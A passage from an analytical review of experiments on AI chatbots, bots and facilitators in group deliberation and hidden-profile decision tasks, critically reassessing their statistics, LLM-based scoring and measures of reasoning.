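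Each participant then spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing answers to fixed questions or watching an unrelated video. The written questions covered the same topics as the chatbot's, and people in the chatbot condition also saw the written questions before their conversation. After a survey, each participant joined two others from the same condition for a ten-minute text chat without AI. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups, split almost equally between the three conditions. A language model scored every relevant message, and each group's score was the average score of its messages.

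The chatbot groups scored 0.23 points per message higher than the video groups (d = 0.31, p = 0.026 after correction for multiple comparisons) and 0.19 points higher than the groups that had answered written questions (d = 0.27, p = 0.039). The written-question groups did not differ detectably from the video groups (d = 0.05). Groups sent about 20 relevant messages each, so the chatbot groups' gain over the video groups was four or five points per discussion. Two people could add about that much by acknowledging an objection they would otherwise have ignored.

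The advantage over the video holds in every reported version of the analysis. The advantage over written questions is less secure. Its p-value rises to 0.054 if each member of a group counts equally, however many messages they sent, and to 0.067 if the analysis compares individuals. The comparison with written questions is also the more informative of the two, so it most needs replication.

### With and without disagreement

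Nearly all the benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In those groups, the chatbot raised quality by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.30 compared with written questions. In the other 88 groups, the differences were 0.04 and 0.07.

Mercier and Landemore would presumably have expected this, since practice in thinking about objections helps little if nobody in the group raises any. But the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published confidence intervals imply a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between the two kinds of group, so the chatbot may have helped both kinds equally. Also, about three-quarters of the like-minded groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic could explain some of the difference.

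Like-minded discussion also made people's positions more extreme, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3. No form of preparation prevented this, and the increase was significant in all three conditions. In groups with disagreement, the change was only 0.04 points.

### What improved?

There is decent evidence that the total score rose, but very little about which part of it did. The average gain of 0.23 points over the video consists of 0.08 for respect for counterarguments, 0.06 for justification, 0.05 for constructive politics and 0.04 for the other four scores combined. None of these differences is significant on its own. Only justification improved significantly compared with written questions (d = 0.27, p = 0.035). But the researchers made 21 comparisons of this kind without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance if there were no real effects.

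Transcripts the researchers published from two participants suggest that a higher score can reflect acknowledging the other side's arguments in the group chat. Both participants strongly opposed facial recognition because of privacy. One answered the written questions and conceded that the technology probably helped to find missing people and criminals on the run. In the group chat, this person talked about police abusing cameras, didn't mention the benefits, and averaged 3.80 points. The other talked to the chatbot, then told the group that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people but that the risks to privacy shouldn't be overlooked. This person averaged 7.40. Both were just as strongly opposed at the end as at the start.

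The researchers chose these two as an illustration, so the gap between them isn't typical. But the lower-scoring person already knew the other side's argument and didn't mention it to the group. Some of the chatbot's benefit may come from getting people to say what they would otherwise keep to themselves, which is useful to the other members but isn't the same as thinking of something new.

The chatbot also did more than ask questions. In this example it raised the public safety argument itself, and its instructions allow it to introduce a competing consideration. In the last two minutes it steers the conversation towards a summary of the user's view, so people can enter the discussion with a tidier version of their own argument. Because it suggests a web search to anyone who asks for a fact, its users looked up outside information more often than other participants. The experiment tested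 all these features together.

### Rated understanding and discussion quality

The surveys would have been a poor guide to which groups went on to argue well.

| Compared with the video | Rated understanding of the policy, before discussion | Quality of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Lower (d = −0.20) | About the same (d = 0.05) |
| Chatbot | About the same (d = −0.02) | Higher (d = 0.31) |

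Rated understanding did not track discussion quality, since it differed between two conditions with equally good discussions and was the same in two where quality differed. How prepared people felt to discuss the policy did not track quality either, although that question is closest to what the index measures. Chatbot users felt no more prepared than people who had watched the video (d = 0.07, p = 0.31).

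On one question, people who had talked to the chatbot reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the video group (d = 0.16) or the writing group (d = 0.17). They also reported more empathy for opponents than the writing group, but not significantly more than the video group.

Most of these differences faded after the discussion, but the writers still rated their own understanding lower, and chatbot users felt more prepared and more empathetic than the writers. The chatbot and video groups no longer differed significantly on any of the six survey questions about the policy and its opponents, so an organiser who used only an exit survey would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect.

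Li and colleagues suggest that the other participants caught up because they got from the group discussion what chatbot users had already got from the chatbot. The timing of opinion changes fits this explanation. In the seven minutes before the discussion, 30 per cent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of writers and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion.

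### People who admitted what they didn't know

The researchers also checked whether people explicitly admitted in their reflections that they lacked knowledge about the policy. People did so in 41.7 per cent of the written answers but only 21.5 per cent of the chatbot conversations, perhaps because the written format included a question about knowledge gaps for everyone, while the chatbot asked about them only when it judged the question useful.

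These admissions account for the drop in rated understanding. Among people who admitted a gap, writers rated their understanding at 4.26 out of 7 and chatbot users at 4.20. Those who didn't averaged 4.95 and 5.08, about the same as the video group's 4.91. So the chatbot doesn't seem to have kept people from noticing their ignorance, though fewer of its users mentioned any. If as many chatbot users as writers had admitted a gap, and the averages had stayed the same, chatbot users would have rated their understanding at about 4.7 overall, close to the writers' rating.

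In this analysis, admitting a gap in one's knowledge had no significant relationship with overall discussion quality (p = 0.12) and was associated with slightly lower scores for justification (p = 0.015). That may only mean that people who know little about a policy have fewer reasons to offer. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and they didn't assign people to admit gaps, so it can't show what effect admitting a gap has. But it doesn't support the idea, popular since the first experiments on explaining policies, that making people less confident will improve the discussion that follows.

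### Whose arguments are they?

ArgumentBot takes part in the discussion, whereas the AI Reflector is used only before it starts. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and compiled a list from their answers. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed the topic by text for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random, and posted it after the words "Have you considered", without asking anyone to respond.

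The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. The bot appeared under the name Alex, with or without a moderator label, and in the second experiment some groups also learned that it was an AI. The researchers removed the bot's messages and counted how many different arguments from the list participants mentioned.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
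|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | – | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | – | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot raised between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without it. The researchers' main measure was arguments per participant, which was significantly higher with the bot overall in both experiments (by 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations). When the bot's roles were considered separately in the second experiment, the difference was significant only when it was a moderator. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

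Removing the bot's messages doesn't remove its influence, because a participant who agrees with one of its arguments will often mention it. The bot made about three arguments per discussion, so the whole increase could come from participants repeating just one or two of them. Vuk and colleagues leave open whether participants adopted the bot's arguments or thought of new ones in response.

Participants seem both to build on the bot's arguments and to develop new ones with each other. In one group, the bot pointed out that AI can spot rare symptoms that people miss. A participant agreed, adding that AI has larger databases and could replace a nurse in detecting problems. Another then asked whether nurses would lose their jobs, a concern that came out of the exchange between the two participants.

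Researchers could test whether the bot prompted people to think of other arguments or whether they mostly repeated the ones it posted, without recruiting anyone new. They could run the bot on the transcripts of the groups that didn't have it, record which arguments it would have posted, and then count every group's arguments without those the bot posted or would have posted. If the groups with the bot still raised more arguments, it had prompted people to think of others. If the difference disappeared, the participants had mostly repeated the bot's arguments.

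Repeating a good argument has some value. If Mercier and Landemore are right that people judge other people's arguments fairly well, a bot that supplies missing arguments gives participants something to judge. But a count of arguments doesn't show that anyone judged them. Someone who writes "yes, reliability" gets the same credit as someone who explains when a machine is more reliable than a doctor.

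In every version of both experiments, participants with the bot reported encountering more arguments they hadn't considered before, and these reports were accurate because the bot had posted some. The largest reported increase, 0.29 standard deviations, was in the second experiment's groups where the bot appeared as an ordinary participant. But those participants raised no more arguments each than people without a bot (a difference of −0.01).

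In the second experiment, participants with the bot gave lower ratings on other measures. They felt that people had a less equal opportunity to contribute, although the balance of messages hadn't changed, and in most conditions they found the discussion less representative. The researchers suspect that the bot's interventions were distracting in such a short discussion, particularly because they often didn't fit what people were talking about.

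### Supportive and contrarian teammates

An AI teammate argues alongside people throughout a discussion. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2026), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 university students discuss how to program a self-driving car that must choose between its passenger and pedestrians. The discussions took place in groups of three, and in some groups a GPT-5 agent posed as the third student. The agent was either supportive and sought consensus, or was sceptical and tended to disagree. Only about a quarter of the students who had an AI teammate recognised that it was an AI.

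Two trained people coded the students' claims. With the supportive AI, 86 per cent of claims came with a reason, a qualification or both, compared with 77 per cent with the contrarian AI and 76 per cent in the all-human groups. The difference between the supportive AI and the all-human groups was significant (p = 0.028). The type of teammate had no significant effect on whether students changed their decision or how complex their written justifications were afterwards.

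This result fits poorly with the argumentative theory, which suggests that people would reason better with the teammate that disagreed. The coding method may partly explain it. Coders counted a claim such as "maybe it should swerve" as better reasoning than "it should swerve", even though neither includes a reason, and people may hedge more in a friendly conversation.

A companion study, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), offers some support for this. It put similar agents into groups that had to rank 12 items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. The study involved 212 people in 92 groups. Neither agent changed how much people wrote or how evenly they took part, but the pattern of arguments changed. Discussions with the supportive AI more often combined hedged claims with casual remarks, while those with the contrarian AI more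 often combined plain claims with claims backed by reasons.

The patterns in the companion study probably reflect the AI's own messages as well as the participants'. Coders labelled 3,160 messages, and the human participants typically sent 10 to 12 each, or roughly 2,300 in total. The 64 AI agents' messages would account for most of the rest. A contrarian agent that keeps giving reasons will make a discussion look well argued even if the two people in it argue no differently. The self-driving car study is more informative here because its main measure covers only what the students wrote.

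The survival task has an expert answer, so the coders could also record whether people applied a principle correctly, which the DQI doesn't cover. They found 440 messages that applied a principle correctly and 171 that misapplied one. Yan and colleagues report that the share of correct reasoning in a person's messages predicted how much that person's own ranking improved, but the amount they wrote didn't.

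### Anecdotes and opinion shifts

If the quality of arguments matters, people should respond more to good ones. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tested this with data from a 2021 event on the Stanford platform, which had 617 participants from American colleges and universities. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements on how far each supported a proposal, how well the speaker justified the point and how novel it was, then compared these ratings with changes in each group's opinions.

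Groups that expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it. An extra half point of support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of about 0.8 points out of 10. When justification scored one point above average on a scale from 1 to 5, the same extra support was associated with a shift of about 1.0. The pattern also appeared among people who hadn't spoken about the proposal. Novelty made no significant difference.

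Goyal and colleagues suggest that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. However, their justification score measures whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". Under the Discourse Quality Index, a claim supported only by illustrations scores 1 out of 3, where 0 means no justification. The finding is therefore better evidence that examples and anecdotes persuade people than that sound reasoning does.

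This conclusion is also less certain than the contrast between justification and novelty suggests. The estimate for novelty is imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference between the justification and novelty estimates. The study is also observational, as its authors stress, so the change of opinion may have come before the justified argument. For instance, someone who changed their mind while reading the briefing might then give an example when speaking in favour of the proposal.

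### When a language model does the scoring

Scoring Li's 391 discussions by hand would take more than 50,000 judgements, so researchers use language models. Li and colleagues ran Gemma 4, an open model from Google, three times on every message. Its scores for each group were highly consistent across runs (a correlation of 0.95) and agreed well with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model (0.88).

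Agreement with human raters was lower. Three online raters scored each of 108 messages, and their combined total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. The totals were within one point of each other for 48 per cent of messages. The correlation was 0.74 for level of justification, 0.49 for counterarguments and only 0.05 for respect towards groups. That last figure is low partly because nearly every message gets the same score for respect. But the researchers name respect for groups as one of the things that drove the chatbot's benefit where people disagreed, and there is almost no evidence that the model's scores and the human raters' scores for it were measuring the same thing.

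Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since all three raters agreed on whether a message was relevant only 84 per cent of the time. Gemma agreed with their majority view 94 per cent of the time. Random scoring errors would make a difference between conditions harder to find, so they can't explain the one Li's team found, but errors that affect one condition more than another could.

Message length is one possible source of error in the scores. In the library example, someone who gives two complete reasons in one message scores 3 for justification. If the same person splits them into two messages, each scores 2, so the average falls. Participants in Li's three conditions sent similar numbers of messages, but the analysis doesn't adjust for how long the messages were. Adjusting for length could hide real differences in justification, because giving more reasons takes more words. It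 would be better to rewrite some messages at different lengths with the same reasons and see whether the model's scores change. Correcting the spelling and grammar in another set would show whether the model gives higher scores to polished writing.

A second concern is that Gemma also powered the chatbot. Gemma scored only what people wrote to each other, but some of them had just read the chatbot's questions and its summary of their views. If they reused the chatbot's phrasing, and if Gemma gives higher scores to phrasing like its own, their scores would rise without any improvement in their arguments. Gemini may score in a similar way because it comes from the same company, and the researchers don't report whether the chatbot's benefit remains when Gemini does the scoring. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would be an easy check.

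ArgumentBot's results could contain a similar bias. GPT-4o identified the arguments in each comment using the same list as the bot. A participant who echoes the bot uses the list's wording, which is presumably easier to recognise than the same idea worded differently. That would raise the count only in the groups that had the bot. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 80 per cent of 100 comments. For Goyal's study, the researchers checked the model's labels for support against human ratings of 40 statements, but relied on earlier work for the justification and novelty scores.

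In a more direct test, readers would compare two discussions of the same policy, one from a chatbot group and one from a video group, and choose the better argued one without knowing which group used the chatbot. If they see the same difference that was measured with Gemma, they should choose the chatbot group's discussion about 59 per cent of the time.

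## Group decisions with a correct answer

A discussion can score well on the quality of its arguments and still reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers can detect this with hidden-profile tasks, in which they set the correct answer in advance and divide the facts that support it among the group's members.

### How to hide the best option

Suppose Asha, Bruno and Carol have to choose a site for a clinic. Of the eleven relevant facts, all equally important, seven favour Mill Lane and four favour Station Road. All three know the four facts that favour Station Road and one of the seven that favour Mill Lane. Each also knows two facts favouring Mill Lane that the others don't.

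| | Facts for Mill Lane | Facts for Station Road | Seems better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c, d | Station Road |
| Bruno | 1, 4, 5 | a, b, c, d | Station Road |
| Carol | 1, 6, 7 | a, b, c, d | Station Road |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | a, b, c, d | Mill Lane |

If they voted at once, they would unanimously choose the worse site.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) used the same pattern of facts in an experiment where groups of four students chose a student president from three invented candidates. When the facts were split among members, groups tended to pick whichever candidate had the most support at the start, and discussion did little to correct members' distorted pictures of the candidates. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies,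 which found that groups with split facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact.

### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Asha would prefer Mill Lane if she heard at least two of the four facts that only Bruno or Carol knows. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one person then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, so Asha has only about a 35 per cent chance of hearing at least two of the four. A fact known to all three comes up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

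People also have reasons to prefer familiar facts. Mentioning something that others already know is socially rewarding, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018). People who favour Station Road are also likely to argue for it, which means using the facts that everybody has.

Even when the missing facts come up, people may give them little weight. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) traced failures on these tasks to people judging information by whether it fits their first preference. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged every fact.

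Talking about shared facts isn't always a waste of time, though. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, point out that if Bruno misremembers a fact that everyone knows, Asha or Carol can correct him, but nobody can correct a mistake about a fact that only he knew. Their groups of four chose between election candidates for real money. Groups working from memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts, and groups that kept their fact sheets found it in 12 of 12. (The rounds with fact sheets came last, so practice may have helped too.)

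Repetition can also bias judgements. Fiedler and his co-authors had people listen to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Without repetition, listeners rated applicant D at about 60 out of 100 and applicant B at 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and D's bad ones, B scored 56 and D 55. Telling listeners to ignore repetitions didn't help, as B then scored 60 and D 55. This is relevant to AI facilitators that summarise, because a summary repeats some facts that people have already seen.

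### More facts, but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues gave their groups a particularly hard version of the task. If each favourable fact about a city counts as 1 and each unfavourable one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 across all the facts, Myloria scored 2 and Cragnio scored 0. But on the facts that any one of the five members held, Myloria came first with 3 points and Eldoron scored only 1 or 2, so all the members started out leaning towards the same wrong city.

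The groups had ten minutes to discuss the cities by text. The AI facilitator, GPT-4o, posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. It had the same core instructions as the human facilitators, which were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities beyond what the group said.

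Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator (d = 0.61), 1.6 more than groups that saw a one-time written reminder to share information, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They did this without sending more messages. Much of the gain probably came from quiet members, since every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without a facilitator. The AI named a particular person in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators.

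The groups' choices were no better.

| Help the group had | Chose Eldoron | Mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One written reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the four kinds of group were not significant. Even so, the AI facilitator is unlikely to have produced a large improvement, because a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6.

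The extra facts barely changed which city looked best. The facts that members mentioned favoured Eldoron overall in 63 per cent of the AI groups, compared with 60 per cent of the groups without help. Even if groups had decided by adding up these facts, they would have chosen about equally well with and without the facilitator.

Most groups evidently didn't add up the points. Well over half of the AI groups had put together a case for Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Across all the groups, what members said about Myloria was nearly twice as strongly related to the final choice as what they said about Eldoron. This is consistent with people giving more weight to facts about the city they had liked from the start. But nobody had told them to count every fact equally, so some may have had sensible reasons for caring more about the weather than about public transport.

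### Summaries, nudges and a devil's advocate

In the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used, participants chose among three candidates for a professorship, knowing that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings (for teaching, citations, funding and so on). Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. Every member saw the same four ratings for each candidate, plus two that the other members didn't see.

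A different candidate led on each member's sheet with three exceptional ratings, so a group whose members shared only their leader's count would be stuck in a three-way tie. The rating that broke the tie in A's favour was on the sheet of the member who initially favoured C.

The AI facilitator could send three kinds of message.

| Message | When it was more likely | What it did | Members who saw one (private / shared facilitator) |
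|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several attributes under discussion at once, or people repeating points | Listed the ratings mentioned so far for each candidate | 98% / 100% |
| Nudge | Someone had been silent, or hadn't named a specific attribute | Invited that person to add something | 22% / 59% |
| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement without objections | Made the case for another candidate | 56% / 76% |

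The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the updated conversation. GPT-5 was also instructed to lower the score of any intervention the group had just received. These rules were meant to avoid interrupting people who were getting on well without help.

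The facilitator wasn't given the candidates' ratings or the right answer, but it had two less obvious advantages. The shared version's instructions listed which member held which attributes, so it could ask the right person about collaborations or funding. Telling groups who knows what is one of the few measures that Nicholson and her co-authors list as having improved both information sharing and decisions. The summaries also did some of the group's arithmetic by counting each candidate's exceptional ratings, and the right answer depended on that count alone.

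Both versions raised the share of right choices, from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent. Only the shared version led groups to mention significantly more private information about the right candidate, up from 1.7 to 2.3 of the six ratings that only one member had seen. Groups with private facilitators repeated public facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after adjusting for the number of messages they sent and facts they covered.

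### Why one facilitator helped and the other didn't

Chance probably doesn't explain why the two experiments had different results. The 24-point improvement in the hiring experiment has a rough confidence interval of 7 to 41 points, which doesn't overlap with the interval for Alsobay's AI facilitator. But the experiments differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which of those differences mattered.

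| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Members who start out favouring the right option | None | One |
| How to identify the right option | Members judge the facts themselves | Count the exceptional ratings |
| Discussion time | 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Pay | $3.75, whatever the group chose | $2.80, plus $1.50 each for a unanimous right choice |
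| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds, or on request | When a message seems useful |
| Challenges early agreement | No | Yes |
| A group counts as right if | Most members report the right choice | All three vote for the right choice |

Members' starting preferences could well explain why the hiring and city tasks had different results. In the hiring task, one member already had the right answer and a reason to defend it, while in the city task, someone had to question a choice that all five members liked. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* and concluded that disagreement at the start improves decisions.

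Group size may have made this worse, because with five people in a ten-minute chat, each has less time to speak and more people have to change their minds. Participants in the hiring task also had the advantage of knowing the rule for choosing. Someone who reads that A has four exceptional ratings and B has three can see that A is the right choice, whereas a list of pros and cons for two cities leaves room for argument.

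The bonus is a weaker explanation. Groups without a facilitator could earn it too, so it could explain the improvement only if it made people pay more attention to the facilitator. Lightle's groups also earned more for better choices, but they still did badly when they had to rely on memory.

A devil's advocate seems well suited to a group that has settled on Myloria too soon, but Alsobay's facilitator wasn't instructed to play that role. The wider evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Nicholson's team describe one study in which a devil's advocate improved decisions but also increased personal friction, and another in which each member had to argue for a different candidate, which brought out more information but didn't improve the choice. Córdova's team tested their three interventions only together, so we can't tell from their results which of them helped.

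The newer model may also have helped, particularly if GPT-4o made mistakes in keeping score. Researchers could test this by running Córdova's facilitator on the city task with both models. Alsobay's team has released its experimental platform, which would save them much of the work.

Any such study should include a group that gets a simple rule instead of an AI. In an experiment that Nicholson and her colleagues describe, 40 per cent of face-to-face groups solved a hidden profile when they had to exchange facts before revealing their preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they revealed their preferences first.

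### How much of the improvement was agreement?

A group in the hiring experiment counted as right only if all three members voted for candidate A. A facilitator could therefore raise the score by getting members to agree, without improving their judgement. Groups with a facilitator agreed more often. The paper reports this result as odds ratios, and with 46 groups in each condition, only one set of group counts fits those ratios.

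| | No facilitator | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Right, among unanimous groups | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were about equally likely to be right with or without a facilitator. Half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, compared with 82 per cent of those with one. If the unanimous groups with a facilitator had been right only 65 per cent of the time, the same as those without one, facilitated groups would still have chosen correctly 53 per cent of the time overall. Greater agreement could therefore account for about 21 points of the 24-point difference, leaving 3 for better choices.

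This is probably a little unfair to the facilitators. Groups that agreed without help may have had the easiest discussions, while the facilitated groups that agreed must include some that would otherwise have stayed split. The same accuracy in those harder cases would be an achievement. About three-quarters of the extra unanimous decisions were right, compared with the third that would have been right if the facilitators had just pushed groups towards a candidate at random.

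But a split group may already have had two votes for the right candidate, in which case the third member only had to give in. The published tables don't show how members of split groups voted. The next table shows how the improvement would change if a majority were enough, as it was in Alsobay's experiment.

| Share of split groups with two votes for the right candidate | Right without a facilitator | Right with an AI facilitator | Improvement |
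|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
| One third | 49% | 63% | 13 points |
| Half | 58% | 66% | 8 points |
| Two thirds | 66% | 69% | 3 points |

The calculation assumes that split groups voted the same way in every condition, which may be wrong. Still, it shows that the answer depends heavily on those votes. The researchers must already have them, and publishing them would settle the question.

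An exploratory analysis in the paper also points towards agreement, at least for the private facilitators. The researchers identified which members had seen or heard enough specific ratings by the end to know that A was best. All three members had enough information in 12 of the 46 groups with private facilitators, 15 of those without a facilitator and 19 of those with the shared one. So the groups with private facilitators were no better informed than the groups without help, but they chose correctly far more often. In 15 of their 26 right decisions, at most one member had enough information to prefer A. Members often seem to have gone along with a colleague who happened to be right. They may have had better grounds than this suggests, because hearing "A has three exceptionals" is useful even if nobody names the three.

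Córdova and his co-authors interpret the same figures more favourably, suggesting that private facilitators may help a group act on one member's good reasons. That would be valuable to a hiring committee, but it is weaker evidence that the group's members reasoned better.

Agreement within groups may also help explain why the two experiments had different results. In the city task, all members reported the same decision in about 90 per cent of groups, so the facilitator had few disagreements to resolve. To improve the results, it would have had to change which city groups agreed on, and it didn't.

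### What participants noticed

Participants were good at judging what the facilitators visibly did. In Alsobay's experiment, they rated the AI 0.41 points higher than the human facilitators, on a five-point scale, for encouraging people to share information, and the AI groups did share more. They also rated the AI 0.59 points higher for summarising and 0.38 points higher for being distracting. The distraction isn't surprising, since the AI's messages averaged 79 words and the human facilitators' averaged 9. One participant said that being called on by name "made me feel a bit pressured".

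Participants were much worse at judging whether their group had succeeded. In all four conditions, they rated their own success and their group's productivity highly, although about three-quarters of the groups had chosen the wrong city.

In the hiring experiment, participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on all eight questions about it, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. The largest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it (d = 0.44). The preference is understandable, since some people disliked not knowing what the AI was telling their colleagues. But both versions led to 26 right decisions, so the preference was a poor guide to the outcome, as it was in the charity allocation experiments.

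Participants also rated how well their group had pooled information and weighed the options. These ratings did not differ significantly between groups with and without a facilitator, so an organiser who relied on them would have missed a 24-point difference in correct decisions.

### From invented candidates to public policy

Hidden-profile tasks have a right answer because researchers decide in advance what counts in an option's favour. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean the candidate that most of the group's information supported, but they said this didn't make the candidate correct.

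On a contested policy, people disagree about what should count. After pooling all eleven facts about the clinic with Asha and Carol, Bruno could reason well and still disagree with them, because he cares most about patients who come by bus and the only bus stop is on Station Road. In the example, Mill Lane was the right answer on the assumption that every fact mattered equally.

Members of these experimental groups also had no reason to want different outcomes. Someone at a citizens' assembly who strongly opposes a new road might withhold a fact that supports it, and a facilitator that nudges quiet people may not get them to share it. An AI that argues for a neglected option will also look less neutral when the option is a tax rise than when it is a fictional professor.

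The need to get people to share what only they know should carry over. If one resident knows that Mill Lane floods every winter, the group will make a better-informed decision once she says so, whatever its members value. Researchers could test this on a real policy question, even one with no right answer, by giving each participant a few true facts that the others don't have, counting how many come up, and then quizzing everyone on the facts they weren't given. In the ArgumentBot experiments, researchers counted arguments in a similar way but didn't control who knew which argument beforehand.

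Applying the hiring experiment's headline result to decisions without a known correct answer would be riskier. With a facilitator, 25 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong candidate, up from 17 per cent without one. The researchers could count those mistakes because they had set the correct answer themselves. If the same facilitator helped a citizens' assembly choose between transport plans, the organiser would see that many more groups had reached agreement, but not whether they had agreed on the wrong plan.

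## Reasoning without the tool

The AI facilitators in the hiring and city experiments stayed in the chat until the groups had decided. Help during the discussion is enough for a committee that only wants to pick the right candidate. But many people value deliberation because they think it makes people better citizens, and a tool contributes to that only if its users reason better after they stop using it.

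A benefit can last through retention, which means still knowing or being able to do something after a delay, or through transfer, which means applying it to a new problem. Suppose a chatbot presses a resident for objections to her own view on congestion charging. If she can still state the best objection a month later, she has retained something. If she looks for weak points in her own position without prompting at a later meeting about closing a school, the habit has transferred. A quiz on congestion charging straight after the conversation would not test retention or transfer. Transfer is usually harder to produce, especially when the new problem looks nothing like the old one.

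A tool could also leave people worse off through cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do one's thinking. Offloading is often sensible, as with a shopping list, but it becomes a problem when doing the thinking would have taught the person something. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* connects this to an old finding that people remember material longer when they have worked through its meaning. Someone who reads an AI's finished analysis skips that work.

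### Measuring one person's reasoning

Testing for transfer requires a measure that doesn't depend on the topic of the deliberation. Psychologists have several, but all have weaknesses.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005, gives one point for each correct answer to three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents. Published estimates of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, mostly fall between about 0.6 and 0.7 for the three puzzles, which is low for judging an individual but usable for comparing large groups.

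The test partly measures arithmetic, and it has become so famous that many online participants already know the answers. Giving it twice in one study adds a practice effect, because people remember the puzzles or work them out in between. A control group takes out the average practice effect, but it can't help with people who got everything right the first time and have no room to improve. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016) offers replacement puzzles that need less arithmetic. One asks what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. (Second.)

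Participants at home can now also ask a chatbot. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people adapted CRT puzzles with an AI available and secretly varied whether its answers were right. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Their experiments are about reasoning with a tool, but they are also a reason to be cautious about using the CRT online to test reasoning without one.

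Scales of actively open-minded thinking measure people's views on how one should reason. A typical item is "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs", and the score is the average level of agreement, with items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" counted in reverse. Long versions usually have an alpha above 0.8, and versions with seven or eight items are nearer 0.7. After a chatbot has spent ten minutes asking someone to consider the other side, that person also knows which answers sound good, so their score could rise even if their reasoning hasn't improved. Religious respondents may also take "beliefs" to mean their faith, which lowers their scores for reasons that have little to do with how they reason about policy questions such as bus fares.

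Argument evaluation tests come closer to what deliberation requires. Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed one in the 1990s in which people read an invented character's opinion, an objection to it and the character's reply, and then rate how strong the reply is. A person's score measures how strongly experts' ratings of the same replies predict the person's own, after allowing for whether the person shares the character's opinion. Someone who gives high ratings to every reply they agree with gets a low score, even if some of those replies are good. But each score is noisy because it is based on only about two dozen ratings.

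The Watson-Glaser test, which employers use, includes a section on telling strong arguments from weak ones. Its reliability is around 0.8 for the whole test and lower for single sections. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, object that such tests direct people to an already identified problem. A question like "What is the flaw in this reasoning?" reveals that there is a flaw, but people at a public meeting have to notice flaws without that prompt.

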